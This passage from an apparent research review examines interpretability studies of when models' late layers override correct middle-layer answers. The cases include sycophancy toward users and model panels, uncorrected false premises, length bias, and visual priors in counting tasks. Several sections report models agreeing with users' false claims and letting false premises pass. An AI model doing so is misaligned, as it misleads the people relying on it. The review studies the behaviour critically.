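Calling the model's answer "wrong" is also questionable. If every plant in the prompt has the label "sport", a reader could reasonably conclude that "sport" is now the code for plants, and a model that labels a beet "sport" would be following that code. To test this, Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with the meaningless labels A and B in one dataset of film reviews. Accuracy fell in the late layers with both kinds of label. But the middle layers did better than chance only with the meaningful labels, so their correct answers must depend on the ordinary meaning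 of "Positive" and "Negative". This control can't rule out that the late layers are applying the code that the demonstrations define.

### A user who is wrong

Models tend to agree with a user even when the user states a false belief, which is called sycophancy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. Before each question they put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions that a model would have got wrong without the stated opinion, so they don't measure how often the opinion turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

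Whether users claimed to be beginners or experts made almost no difference, changing any one model's agreement rate by at most 4.4 points. Grammatical person mattered more, since "I believe" produced 13.6 points more agreement on average than "they believe".

For the layer-by-layer analysis, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and turned the four options' logits into a decision score:

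DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

At every layer, the leading option gets a score of 1 and the last one gets 0, so the scores don't show how large the lead is. In the first ten layers, neither the correct option nor the user's option stands out. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct option pulls ahead if the prompt contains no opinion. If the prompt does contain one, the user's option pulls ahead instead, and its advantage becomes clear around layer 19.

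Wang and colleagues note that the model never develops a strong preference for the correct answer when the user has stated an opinion. On average, the opinion prevents the correct answer from taking the lead, so this is not an override as defined here, despite the study's title. Individual questions may differ from the average, and some could contain a real override.

Wang and colleagues also used activation patching. Copying a vector from the run without an opinion into the run with one reduced sycophancy in Llama by 36%, and the reverse copy raised it to 47%. However, they copied the vectors at layer 32, the last layer, because the two runs differed most there. Only the output step comes after that layer, so the copy transfers something close to the finished answer and can't show which layers changed the model's preference.

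### Pressure from a panel of models

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, patched at many layers, which makes their experiment more informative about timing. They also used Llama-3.1-8B, and chose 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly with a probability above 80%. They then added arguments from three other language models, all for the same wrong answer. The table shows how often Llama switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

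| How the wrong answer appears in the prompt | Persuasive arguments | Poor arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Three unnamed viewpoints | 35.8% | 10.3% |
| Three unnamed viewpoints and a line saying that all agree | 81.0% | 45.5% |
| Three named models and a line saying that all agree | 75.8% | 30.3% |
| The same text, presented as Llama's own earlier replies | 97.8% | 93.0% |
| The same text, presented as the output of a tool | 98.0% | 99.8% |

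When a user insisted on the wrong answer without any panel, Llama switched in 44.0% of cases. The line announcing agreement therefore accounts for much of the switching, and the quality of the arguments hardly matters once they appear as Llama's own replies or as tool output. When just one of the three named models argued for the right answer, the switching rate fell from 75.8% to 5.3%.

For the patching test, Kumarappan and Mujoo ran each question without the panel, saved the vector at the position where Llama produces its answer, and copied it into the run with the panel. The panel lowers the average probability of the correct answer by 0.764. The copy recovers the following amounts:

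| Layer of the copy | Recovered probability |
|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | about 0 |
| 14 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 0.668 |
| 18 and later | about 0.74 |

A copy at layer 10 fails because later layers still have access to the panel's text and can change the answer again. A copy at layer 18 succeeds because the layers after it add almost no further error. So the wrong answer must enter between about layers 14 and 18 of 32. Within this range, patching the attention parts has a measurable effect, but patching the MLPs doesn't. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

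This is broadly consistent with Wang and colleagues' results, although they describe sycophancy as a late-layer effect. Their decision scores for the same Llama model separate between layers 16 and 19, and in Kumarappan and Mujoo's lens results the wrong answer is ahead from layer 17. Both studies suggest that the outcome is mostly settled well before the last layers, and neither shows that the right answer was clearly ahead earlier.

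Another experiment suggests that the model doesn't keep strong support for the correct answer when the panel sways it toward a wrong one. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a vector into many separate features, at layer 19. They took the 100 features that the panel had changed most and reset them to their usual values. The probability of the panel's answer dropped by 21.9 points, but the correct answer gained only 3.5. Most of the rest went to the other two wrong options. If the panel had only added support for its own answer and left strong support for the correct one in place, removing its influence should have brought the correct answer back.

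Kumarappan and Mujoo found that the models they tested could be swayed by a user without training on human ratings. Many researchers attribute sycophancy to this training because it can reward agreement. The study compared instruction-tuned models from four families with their base models, which had only learned to predict text. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model gave in at least as often. Training on ratings may well still affect how often a model agrees with a user.

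### Does the model notice the error?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that a model that agrees with a false claim has usually detected that it is false. The study covers twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and compares two tasks. In one, the user says, "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?" In the other, the model classifies a statement as true or false. Pandey measured how much each attention head's contribution to the residual stream changes when the claim is false instead of true.

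The heads that change most are largely the same in both tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tasks share 13 of their top 15 heads, and across the twelve models the shared fraction ranges from 40% to 87%. Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed accuracy on true-or-false questions, which went from 69% to 70%. These heads evidently help Gemma contradict a user and, unlike false induction heads, help preserve the correct answer.

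Pandey concludes that the models register the error and agree anyway. The Gemma result supports this only in part. Gemma's accuracy on true-or-false questions did not fall, so components other than the 13 heads must contribute to its judgement that a claim is false. The result also varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the shared heads reduced agreement by 61 points instead of increasing it, and accuracy on true-or-false questions was no better than guessing, at 50% before and after. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the output of 57 shared heads with its average made no more difference than doing the same to random heads, perhaps because a large model has many components that can stand in for one another.

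Another analysis in the same study bears more directly on overrides. At each layer, Pandey averaged the log-odds between the two possible replies over trials where the model rightly disagreed, then subtracted the average for trials where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference reaches 20.1 at layer 19 of 26 and falls to 8.9 at the output. In Mistral-7B, it falls from 6.6 at layer 30 of 32 to 3.5 at the output. In Llama-3.1-70B, it is largest at the output, at 1.9.

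Pandey interprets the decline in the two smaller models as a sign that they find the correct answer and then override it, but the difference between sycophantic trials, where the model gives in, and other trials can shrink even if the sycophantic trials don't change. Suppose the sycophantic trials average −5 at both the middle layer and the output, while the others fall from 15 to 4. The difference then falls from 20 to 9, although the sycophantic trials favoured agreement at both points. To show an override, one would need to check, for each sycophantic trial, whether the model favoured disagreement at any earlier layer.

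Models also fail to correct false claims when nobody is pressing them to agree. For *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests with a false premise. One asks for a summary of Einstein's speech accepting the Nobel Prize for relativity, although he won it for his work on the photoelectric effect. Models nearly always corrected the false claim when they received it alone. The researchers then put the same claim into an ordinary task, with some background, a required format and an instruction not to add unrequested comments.

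GPT-5.1 corrected 289 of the claims in isolation but let 259 of those (89.6%) pass when they were part of a task. The rate was 31.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.3% for Qwen3.5-Plus, which had the lowest rate of the eight models. Chen and colleagues tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and the median number of attempts before a model complied was between one and four, so the rates for a single request are probably lower.

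One study compared 134 pairs of runs of Qwen3.5-9B in which the model corrected a false claim presented alone but went along with it when it was part of a task. At the last token of the prompt, the vectors from the two kinds of run overlap at layers 3 to 7 and are furthest apart at layers 11 to 23. Some separation is expected because the prompts differ, but a steering experiment suggests that it also affects whether the model corrects the claim. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of run to the residual stream raised the correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. This worked best at layer 11, and random directions had much less effect. The steering also lowered accuracy on a general reasoning test from 77.6% to 61.0%.

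It is well established that Qwen has the relevant knowledge, because it corrects the false claim when asked about it directly. The evidence that it recognises the error during the task is weaker. The vectors at the words of the claim are nearly identical in the two runs, and the model assigns those words about the same probability in both. But the words are the same, so this would also be true if the model had not recognised the error in either run. Chen and colleagues don't show that a correction was the top prediction at a middle layer and was then overridden by later layers.

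### Long wrong options

A prompt can mislead a model without asserting anything false. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested whether vision-language models could match a picture of a bird to one of four descriptions, and varied the length of the descriptions. When all four were long, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right one 64.9% of the time. It was right 93.4% of the time when only the correct description was long, and 26.6% of the time, about the level of guessing, when only the correct description was short.

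They then tracked the probability of each answer option through the model's 28 layers on 200 questions with a short correct answer. In the 144 questions the model got wrong, the correct option and the average long distractor both start near 0.25. In layers 20 to 28, the correct option falls to 0.10 and each long distractor rises to 0.31 on average. In the 56 questions it got right, the correct option rises to 0.73 and each distractor falls to 0.06.

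The curves alone don't establish Atabuzzaman and colleagues' claim that the late layers suppress visual evidence present in the earlier ones. The researchers sorted the questions by the final answer, so the curves had to end up on opposite sides. Every option also starts at 0.25, which is what a layer with no information about the bird would give. In one question the study describes, the short correct option leads at first, loses the lead at layer 7 and ends with 0.31 against 0.65 for a long distractor. But that early lead could be chance, because an uninformed layer would rank the correct one of four options highest a quarter of the time.

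The study's attempt to use the early layers shows that they contain little information about the correct answer. Atabuzzaman and colleagues averaged layers 5 to 12 to get an early answer, and replaced the final answer with it when the disagreement between the two suggested a bias towards length. Accuracy rose from 26.6% to 45.5% when the correct option was short, but fell from 93.4% to 24.7% when it was long.

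Replacing the early layers' answers with random guesses would have given nearly the same results. If the correct option is the only short one, a random guess turns a quarter of the wrong answers into right ones, for an accuracy of 26.6 + 73.4 / 4 = 45.0%. If it is the only long one, a random guess preserves a quarter of the right answers, for an accuracy of 93.4 / 4 = 23.4%. Layers 5 to 12 therefore seem to hold almost no answer that the output step can decode. If the correct bird ever ranked first for good reasons, it must have done so after layer 12.

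Blurring the images made long distractors take over earlier, at a median of layer 11 instead of layer 19. This suggests that visual information delays the preference for long options, and it is better evidence than the average curves that the two compete inside the model.

### Is following the prompt an error?

Most of these experiments count an answer as wrong when it differs from an answer key. But a good reasoner changes its mind when it receives new information, and sometimes that information is misleading. Suppose a model is 90% sure of answer D and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other three options. D is then 27 times as likely as B. Now a user who is right half the time, and whose errors are spread evenly among the other options, says the answer is B. This statement is three times as likely if B is correct as if D is, so D remains nine times as likely as B, and the model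 should keep it. But if three independent sources, each right 80% of the time with errors spread the same way, all say B, the evidence favours B by a factor of 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728. B is now 64 times as likely as D, and the model should switch.

By this standard, a model that gives in to a lone user is usually making a mistake, but giving in to a unanimous panel may be reasonable if its members are reliable and independent. Other language models may share the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than calculated. A model also should not find a poor argument convincing because it appears as the output of a tool.

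Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is a failure of a useful ability. A model has to revise its answers based on what it reads, but it goes wrong when it gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions the models could answer correctly. Each prompt supported a plausible wrong answer, and the researchers varied who had supposedly suggested it.

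The models followed experts, reference works and tools much more often than they followed the user, which suggests that a tendency to please the user wasn't the main influence. The higher a source's stated accuracy, the more often the models followed it, and when the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, they more often chose the source's. Whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer made little difference. However, the user's opinion had more influence than a neutral third party's, so the models didn't treat the user as just another source.

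Models that resist users also tend to resist good advice. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions in this comparison, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus also rejected many useful corrections.

To find out whether the two behaviours share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues looked for the weights that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They estimated how much zeroing each weight would reduce the probability of a sycophantic answer. Then they zeroed the 1,000 weights with the largest estimated effect, about one in ten million, skipping any that matter for ordinary questions and instructions. Sycophancy fell, including on new questions and wordings, and general ability hardly changed.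 But the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources.

When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours seem to share only some of their weights. The pruned models could still learn meaningless labels from demonstrations, which suggests that copying labels, as false induction heads do, relies at least partly on different weights from accepting someone's claim.

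The pruning results raise a problem for stopping early as a defence against misleading prompts, because useful corrections might take effect in the same layers as harmful suggestions. The results don't show in which layers the updating happens. GPT-J lost only 1.5 points on correctly labelled examples when it ran without its late layers. But those labels agreed with the ordinary meaning of the words, so this result doesn't show what happens when a model needs the prompt to correct its own mistake.

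## When do a model's own expectations override what it read or saw?

A model can also answer wrongly when nothing in its input is misleading. Asked how many legs an ostrich has in a photo edited to give it a third, a vision-language model will often answer "two", as it would for any other ostrich. Researchers attribute such errors to the model's prior. Some argue that the model first finds the correct answer and that its late layers then replace it with the usual one, much as the proposed safety prior replaces a winning sacrifice in chess. Most of the evidence comes from counting tasks and questions about unusual pictures.

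### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct count was 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, and the models had to give it as the next token, without writing out any steps. They did little better than guessing. The basic Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts. These are all small models from 2024, so their errors don't show how well current models count.

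Probes could nevertheless recover the correct count at the last token of the word, with more than 80% accuracy in most layers on words they had not seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% in every layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer. Some of the information therefore seems to get lost between the word and the answer.

Even at the word "apple", the model may not have counted anything, because a probe trained on the letter "p" could work out the number of "p"s from general information about the word's spelling.

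To find out what the late layers do, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 words that each model had got wrong. They measured the gap

gap = P(the model's final answer) − P(the correct count)

at successive points in the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP of the second-to-last layer widens the gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention part of the last layer by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late widening comes from the last MLP, which adds about 7.5 points. They conclude that these components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed.

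But a gap can widen without any override. Suppose the correct count is 2 and the model answers "1":

| | P("1"), wrong | P("2"), correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Output | 55% | 25% | 30 points |

Here the gap grows by 29 points even though the correct count never led and its probability rose. The gap starts near zero because both digits have almost no probability early in the network. It has to be positive at the output because the researchers selected words that the model got wrong, so some widening is inevitable. An override would appear as a negative gap at a middle layer, and we can't tell from the average increases how many words had one.

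Activation patching gives better evidence that something in the late layers pushes the answer away from the correct count. The researchers copied the output of single attention heads from a run on one prompt into a run on another, and checked whether this moved the answer towards the first prompt's correct count. Copying the output of one late head in Qwen2.5-3B moved the answer away from that count by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two runs. However, they used only pairs in which the model already favoured the correct count on the first prompt, so the head had not caused an override on that prompt.

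### Counting repeated words

A model can also miscount a list of identical words. In the main prompt of *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026), the model has to count how often "apple" appears in a list of ten words, all of them "apple". The table shows each model's answer and the depth from which a wrong answer stays ahead.

| Model | Answer | Depth at which the error locks in |
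|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | none |

Probes could recover the correct count from all five models. In Llama-3.2-1B, their R² was above 0.99 (1 is perfect) from the first layer on. But every extra "apple" also makes the prompt one token longer, so a probe could get the count from the prompt's length. The models that count correctly also don't have the highest R². At the last layer, it is 0.93 in Llama-3.2-3B, which answers "14", but only 0.86 and 0.84 in the two Qwen models that correctly answer "10".

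Venkatesh also used the logit lens to see which number ranks first at each layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the wrong answer "12" ranks first before layer 14, a late layer whose MLP replaces it with "8", which is also wrong. The "12" appears for lists of both seven and fifteen words, so it isn't a count. The correct "10" is among the top five candidates from layer 14 on but never ranks first.

Llama-3.2-3B comes closer to an override. For a list of ten words, "10" leads at layers 24 and 25, and then the MLP of layer 26 moves "14" ahead. The next table shows results for slightly longer lists. Its last column shows the results when the researcher replaced that MLP's output with its average over lists of different words.

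| Words in the list | Leading before layer 26 | Normal answer | Answer with the MLP's output averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 | 13 |

"10" was correct for ten words partly by luck, since it also leads for lists of 11 and 12 words. The model seems to have a rough estimate at this point rather than a fixed default, because "6" leads for seven words and "8" for nine. The MLP then seems to replace this estimate with a worse number. Removing the MLP's usual contribution brings all three answers closer to the truth, although only one is exactly right. In Llama-3.2-1B, setting the output of the layer 14 MLP to zero never restored a correct count.

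The error depends on the prompt's format and wording. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered "10", and the MLP of layer 26 favoured the correct number over the wrong one. Rewording the question as "how many" also gave the correct answer. Venkatesh describes the error as a learned association between lists of repeated words and a fixed number, but nobody has shown why a model would learn to associate such lists with 14. Most of the layer-by-layer results come from a single prompt per condition.

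### Is the evidence in the picture available?

A vision-language model converts a picture into a series of vectors, called image tokens, which its language model processes together with the words of the question. The model may answer wrongly because the image tokens lack the necessary information or because the language model doesn't use the information they contain.

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often each of these happens. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photos. At every layer, they applied the logit lens to the image tokens covering the object and checked how high the correct word ranked against its alternatives, such as "red" against other colours. A small classifier combined the results from all layers, and another checked whether the model had registered the object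 itself.

By this measure, the necessary evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The classifiers may sometimes detect evidence that isn't there, so the researchers also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. They calculated these by adding noise to the objects and assuming that the classifiers detect evidence in the noisy pictures at least as often as they would if the model had encoded none.

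This evidence can be read from the image tokens, but it isn't a leading answer to the question, because those tokens come before the question and can't depend on it. If a photo contains a red traffic light and a green tree, "red" may rank high at one image token and "green" at another before the model processes the question. An error could then mean that the model took the colour from the wrong object, without its prior expectations playing any part.

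As a check, Veikherman and colleagues increased the models' attention to the correct object. This fixed 25.2% of the errors where the classifiers had detected the evidence and 12.0% of the others. The difference suggests that the classifiers detect something useful, although most errors in both groups remained.

### The three-legged ostrich

An override requires the correct answer to first lead at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) looked for it there, using pictures of familiar things edited to change a count, such as the three-legged ostrich. The main analysis covers 197 pairs of normal and edited pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 138 of the normal pictures correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same count for both pictures.

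They trained a probe for each layer on ordinary photos whose objects the model had counted correctly, then applied the probes to edited pictures where the model wrongly answered with the usual count. In 49.8% of these errors in the 3B model and 62.5% in the 7B model, the probe at some middle layer gave the true count more than 50% probability before the usual count overtook it. They considered only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on new ordinary photos, so these results aren't just noise from the first few layers.

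Still, the percentages measure the probe's answers, not the network's own. The standard is also lenient, because the probe has to succeed at only one of many layers. It would help to know how often the probe gives more than 50% probability to a count that is neither the true one nor the usual one.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. They ran the 3B model on the normal picture, but at one layer at a time (layers are numbered 0 to 35), they replaced the vector at the last token of the prompt with the one from the model's run on the edited picture. They measured how much each replacement changed the logit of the edited picture's count minus that of the usual count.

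| Vector replaced after | Average change in logits |
|---|---|
| Layer 26 | 0.067 |
| Layer 27 | 0.223 |
| Layer 35 (the last) | 0.301 |

Replacing the vector at middle layers has hardly any effect, so what the probe detects there has little influence on the answer. Most of the increase at layer 27 comes from its attention part, which brings in information from the picture, so this late component pushes the answer toward the edited count.

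In the last row of the table, the replacement comes after the last layer and transfers the complete result, so 0.301 is the edited picture's entire average effect on the output. It multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by exp(0.301), or about 1.35. An effect this small is enough to explain why the model gives the usual answer.

Other late components could still push the model towards the usual count, but if they did so equally for both pictures, their effect would cancel out in this comparison. The study shows that a probe can often find the true count and that the model makes little use of it, but it doesn't show that the model favoured the true count in earlier layers and that later layers then overrode it.

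### A line and eleven dots

Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, did find a correct answer ahead of the alternatives. Their picture shows a short sloping line on the left and a column of eleven dots on the right. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but people tend to choose a lower one. The average choice of 131 participants fell between the fourth and fifth dots from the top, and only six participants chose the correct one. Five vision-language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash, erred in the same direction. They chose the top dot twice in 299 attempts.

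The researchers looked inside Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the larger open models, whose language model has 64 layers. Probes on the part that converts the picture into vectors predicted which dot a line would hit with an average error of 0.7 dots, while the model's own answers were off by more than four. The researchers then wrote the beginning of the model's answer and used the logit lens to compare the digits 1 to 9 as the next token. The table shows the final probabilities for four beginnings.

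| Beginning of the answer | "1" | "5" |
|---|---|---|
| The line would hit the | 4% | 29% |
| The line would hit dot number | 9% | 19% |
| The topmost dot is the | 94% | 1% |
| The number five is the | 3% | 86% |

With the first three beginnings, "1" becomes the top answer around layers 35 to 45 and reaches 40% to 50%. It remains the top answer after "The topmost dot is the", but after the two beginnings about where the line would hit, numbers around 5 overtake it in the later layers. So the override happens only when the model has to make a visual judgment.

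This matches the definition of an override, but the experiment used a single picture, and its correct answer is always "1". The middle layers may simply default to "1" when a question involves counting from the top. The prompt "The topmost dot is the" also puts "1" in the lead, even though the direction of the line is irrelevant to it. A picture in which the line points to, say, the seventh dot would test this. If "7" took the lead at the same layers, the model would almost certainly have worked it out from the picture. Watanabe and colleagues themselves recommend using pictures whose correct dot is in the middle of the column.

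It's also unclear what replaces the "1". The researchers suggest that the model learned a human bias from people's descriptions of pictures. But Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers averaged 5.2 when counting from the top and 5.4 when counting from the bottom, much as they would if the model simply favoured numbers near the middle. GPT-5.5 Instant's answers averaged 8.0 from the top and 2.5 from the bottom, so it seems to have favoured the same region whichever way it counted.

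Whatever its cause, the error is hard to correct by prompting. Telling the 32B model that the picture shows an illusion, or asking it to ignore its prior knowledge, changed its average answer by at most a quarter of a dot. The average came close to 1 only when the prompt included the correct answer.

### When the picture overrides the prior

Late layers can also replace the usual answer with what the picture shows. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of everyday objects to give them an unusual colour or size, making a strawberry blue, for example. They asked either "What color is this strawberry?" (correct answer "blue") or "What color are most strawberries?" (correct answer "red"). The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the colour questions.

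| Question and picture | LLaVA-Next | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this", edited picture | 81.7 | 83.7 | 82.6 |
| "most", edited picture | 37.9 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| "most", normal picture | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.5 |

The models were good at naming the colour in a picture, even when it was unusual, but had much more trouble ignoring it when asked about the object's usual colour. When LLaVA-Next is shown a blue strawberry and asked about most strawberries, the logit lens shows that it typically favours "red" in the middle and later layers, then switches to "blue" in the last ones. Here the picture seems to override a correct prior. When the question is about "this" strawberry, "blue" is well ahead by the middle layers and rarely loses its lead.

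The effect varies a lot between models. On the "most" colour questions with edited pictures, the lead switched between the usual colour and the pictured one at some layer in 58% of cases in LLaVA-Next, 25% in Qwen2-VL and 11% in Janus-Pro. In those cases, LLaVA-Next and Qwen2-VL switched more often to the pictured colour, while Janus-Pro switched more often to the usual one. These figures count every change of lead, including those in questions that the model eventually got right, so they aren't rates of overrides.

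Golovanevsky and colleagues also changed models' answers by taking the average difference between a model's vectors for "this" and "most" questions and adding it at several middle to late layers. This switched 90% to 94% of colour answers from the usual colour to the pictured one. Subtracting the difference switched only 46% to 57% the other way.

### One pathway for both outcomes

*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) found no sign of a special mechanism for overriding the picture in eleven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Such a mechanism should be active mainly when the picture and the prior disagree. One of the study's pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where most people would expect a parrot. The study included a picture for a model only if that model chose the usual answer without seeing it. When shown the pictures, the models chose the answer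 that the picture supported in 64% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

To trace how the picture affects the answer, they made a grey copy of each picture, which weakened the evidence for the unusual object. They then copied internal values from the run with the grey picture into the run with the original, a few layers at a time. In early layers, this affected the answer only when they copied values at the image tokens, and in late layers mainly when they copied values at the position where the model answers. The evidence moves from the image tokens to the answer position between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. In the nine models that they compared in detail, it arrives at nearly the same depth whether the picture agrees or conflicts with the model's expectations.

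A small number of attention heads add this evidence to the answer. When the researchers replaced the output of the 20 most important heads with its average, 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the picture switched to the prior in ten of the eleven models. When they tripled the heads' deviation from their average, 12% to 33% of the answers that had followed the prior switched to the picture.

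These results suggest a simple account. The model starts out favouring the usual answer, evidence from the picture arrives in the second half of the network, and the prior wins when this evidence is too weak. The true answer never has to lead. The researchers describe the outcome with the formula

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a · ln(τ) − b · π + c

where p is the probability that the picture wins, τ measures how clear the picture is, and π is the model's preference for the usual answer when it sees no picture, in logits. The constants a, b and c differ between models. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a b of 0.22, so a prior that is stronger by 2 logits lowers a 73% chance for the picture to about 64%. Both effects are real, but together they explain only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so most of what decides an individual case remains unknown.

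Vankadaru and DuTell also measured how well the margin between the two answers at a middle layer predicts the final answer, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three quarters of the way through the network, ten of the models scored between 0.72 and 0.93. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 0.57, so its leading answer at this depth barely predicted its final one. The ostrich and dot experiments both relied mainly on other sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. If these behave the same way, a correct answer that leads at a middle layer may not yet reflect much evidence from the picture.

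The answers of three leading commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also followed the picture less often when the researchers blurred it or added noise.

### Why the results differ

The experiments with pictures differ in what counts as correct, which cases the researchers examined and how they read the answer.

| Study | Correct answer | Cases in the main analysis | How the researchers read the answer |
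|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | What the picture shows | Errors that follow the prior | Trained probes |
| Watanabe and colleagues | What the picture shows | One picture, four beginnings | Logit lens |
| Golovanevsky and colleagues | The usual fact, for "most" questions | All edited pictures | Logit lens |
| Vankadaru and DuTell | What the picture shows | All conflicts with the prior | Final answers and patching |

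Much of the apparent disagreement comes from which cases are included. If a set contains only errors in which the model followed its prior, the usual answer has to be ahead at the end, just as the long distractors had to win in the bird questions that the model got wrong. When all conflicts are included, the picture usually wins, and the same model can show both patterns.

The pictures also differ in how much visual evidence they contain. A strawberry's colour covers the whole object, while an extra leg or the exact slope of a line is a small detail. Vankadaru and DuTell found that halving the size of the unexpected object lowered the margin of the answer matching it over the usual answer by 0.6 to 1.1 logits in the four models they tested. The correct answer about a small detail may therefore never lead at any layer, because the detail contributes too little evidence to outweigh the model's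 prior.

Only one of these studies found with the logit lens that a correct answer about a picture led in earlier layers and then lost in later ones, and it used a single picture. Applying the lens to the 197 pairs with edited counts would show in how many of those errors the true count was leading at an earlier layer.

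## Was the correct answer really there, or does the measurement suggest it?

Researchers look for overrides by checking whether the correct answer appears in a network's middle layers. Because they already know the answer and can check dozens of layers for it, they will sometimes find it by chance. The tool that decodes the layers can also misread them. Either problem can lead researchers to report an override that never happened, and studies differ in how well they guard against both.

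### Lucky guesses

Suppose a question has three options, and a researcher reads an answer from each of four middle layers. If those answers are random and independent, all four are wrong with probability (2/3)^4, or about 20%, so at least one is correct about 80% of the time. If the researcher counts any correct answer from these layers as one the network later overrode, the network will seem to override a correct answer in about four out of five of its errors, even though its middle layers held no information about the answer.

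In the set of 10,000 mixed puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the right move first in about 40% of Leela's failures. Guessing would give about the same share. With 30 legal moves and 15 independent guesses, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (29/30)^15, or about 40%. That figure alone is therefore no evidence that Leela finds good moves and then discards them.

Neighbouring layers in Leela share most of the running sum, so 15 layers amount to far fewer than 15 independent guesses. This lowers the baseline. But the early layers favour captures, and the solution to a puzzle is often a capture, which raises the baseline. If a position has six captures and each guess is a random one of them, three independent guesses include any given capture 42% of the time.

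The timing of the lead is better evidence. If 15 layers each picked one of 30 moves at random, the right move would rank first after layer 13 in about 8% of the cases where at least one layer picked it. In the forgotten puzzles, it ranks first after that layer in 43.7%. This rules out random guessing, but layer 13 already plays fairly well, and a fairly good player sometimes solves a puzzle that a stronger one misses. The look-ahead tests address this objection more directly. Cutting a single connection that carries information about later moves removed the right move's lead in about three in ten of the puzzles tested.

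Researchers who lack such a test can still choose one layer in advance and compare how often the correct answer leads there with how often the other rejected answers do. Suppose a model answers 300 four-option questions incorrectly. At layer 20, its final answer already leads in 180 of them, and one of the other three options leads in the remaining 120. If layer 20 has no information about the correct answer, that answer should lead in about 40 of the 120. If it leads in 80, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

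Halawi and colleagues cut GPT-J off after layer 16 on every prompt, so their gain of 10 points doesn't come from picking the best layer for each prompt after the fact. But a misleading prompt can push the model's final accuracy below chance, and then even a layer with random answers will beat the final output, as in the questions about birds with long wrong descriptions. A middle layer's accuracy therefore has to be higher than both chance and the final output's to suggest that the correct answer was there.

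### Misreadings

The logit lens can misread a middle layer that stores information in different directions from the last layer, a problem researchers call drift. A word can then get the highest score because its row in the unembedding matrix happens to overlap with something unrelated in the middle layer's vector.

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, shows how large this kind of error can be. The study concerns the opposite of an override, a middle layer that favours the wrong answer before later layers correct it. Deng used 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in an element that reverses the correct answer, such as a negation. The same two candidate answers apply to both prompts, and at each layer l the measure is

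D_l = margin_l(first prompt) − margin_l(second prompt)

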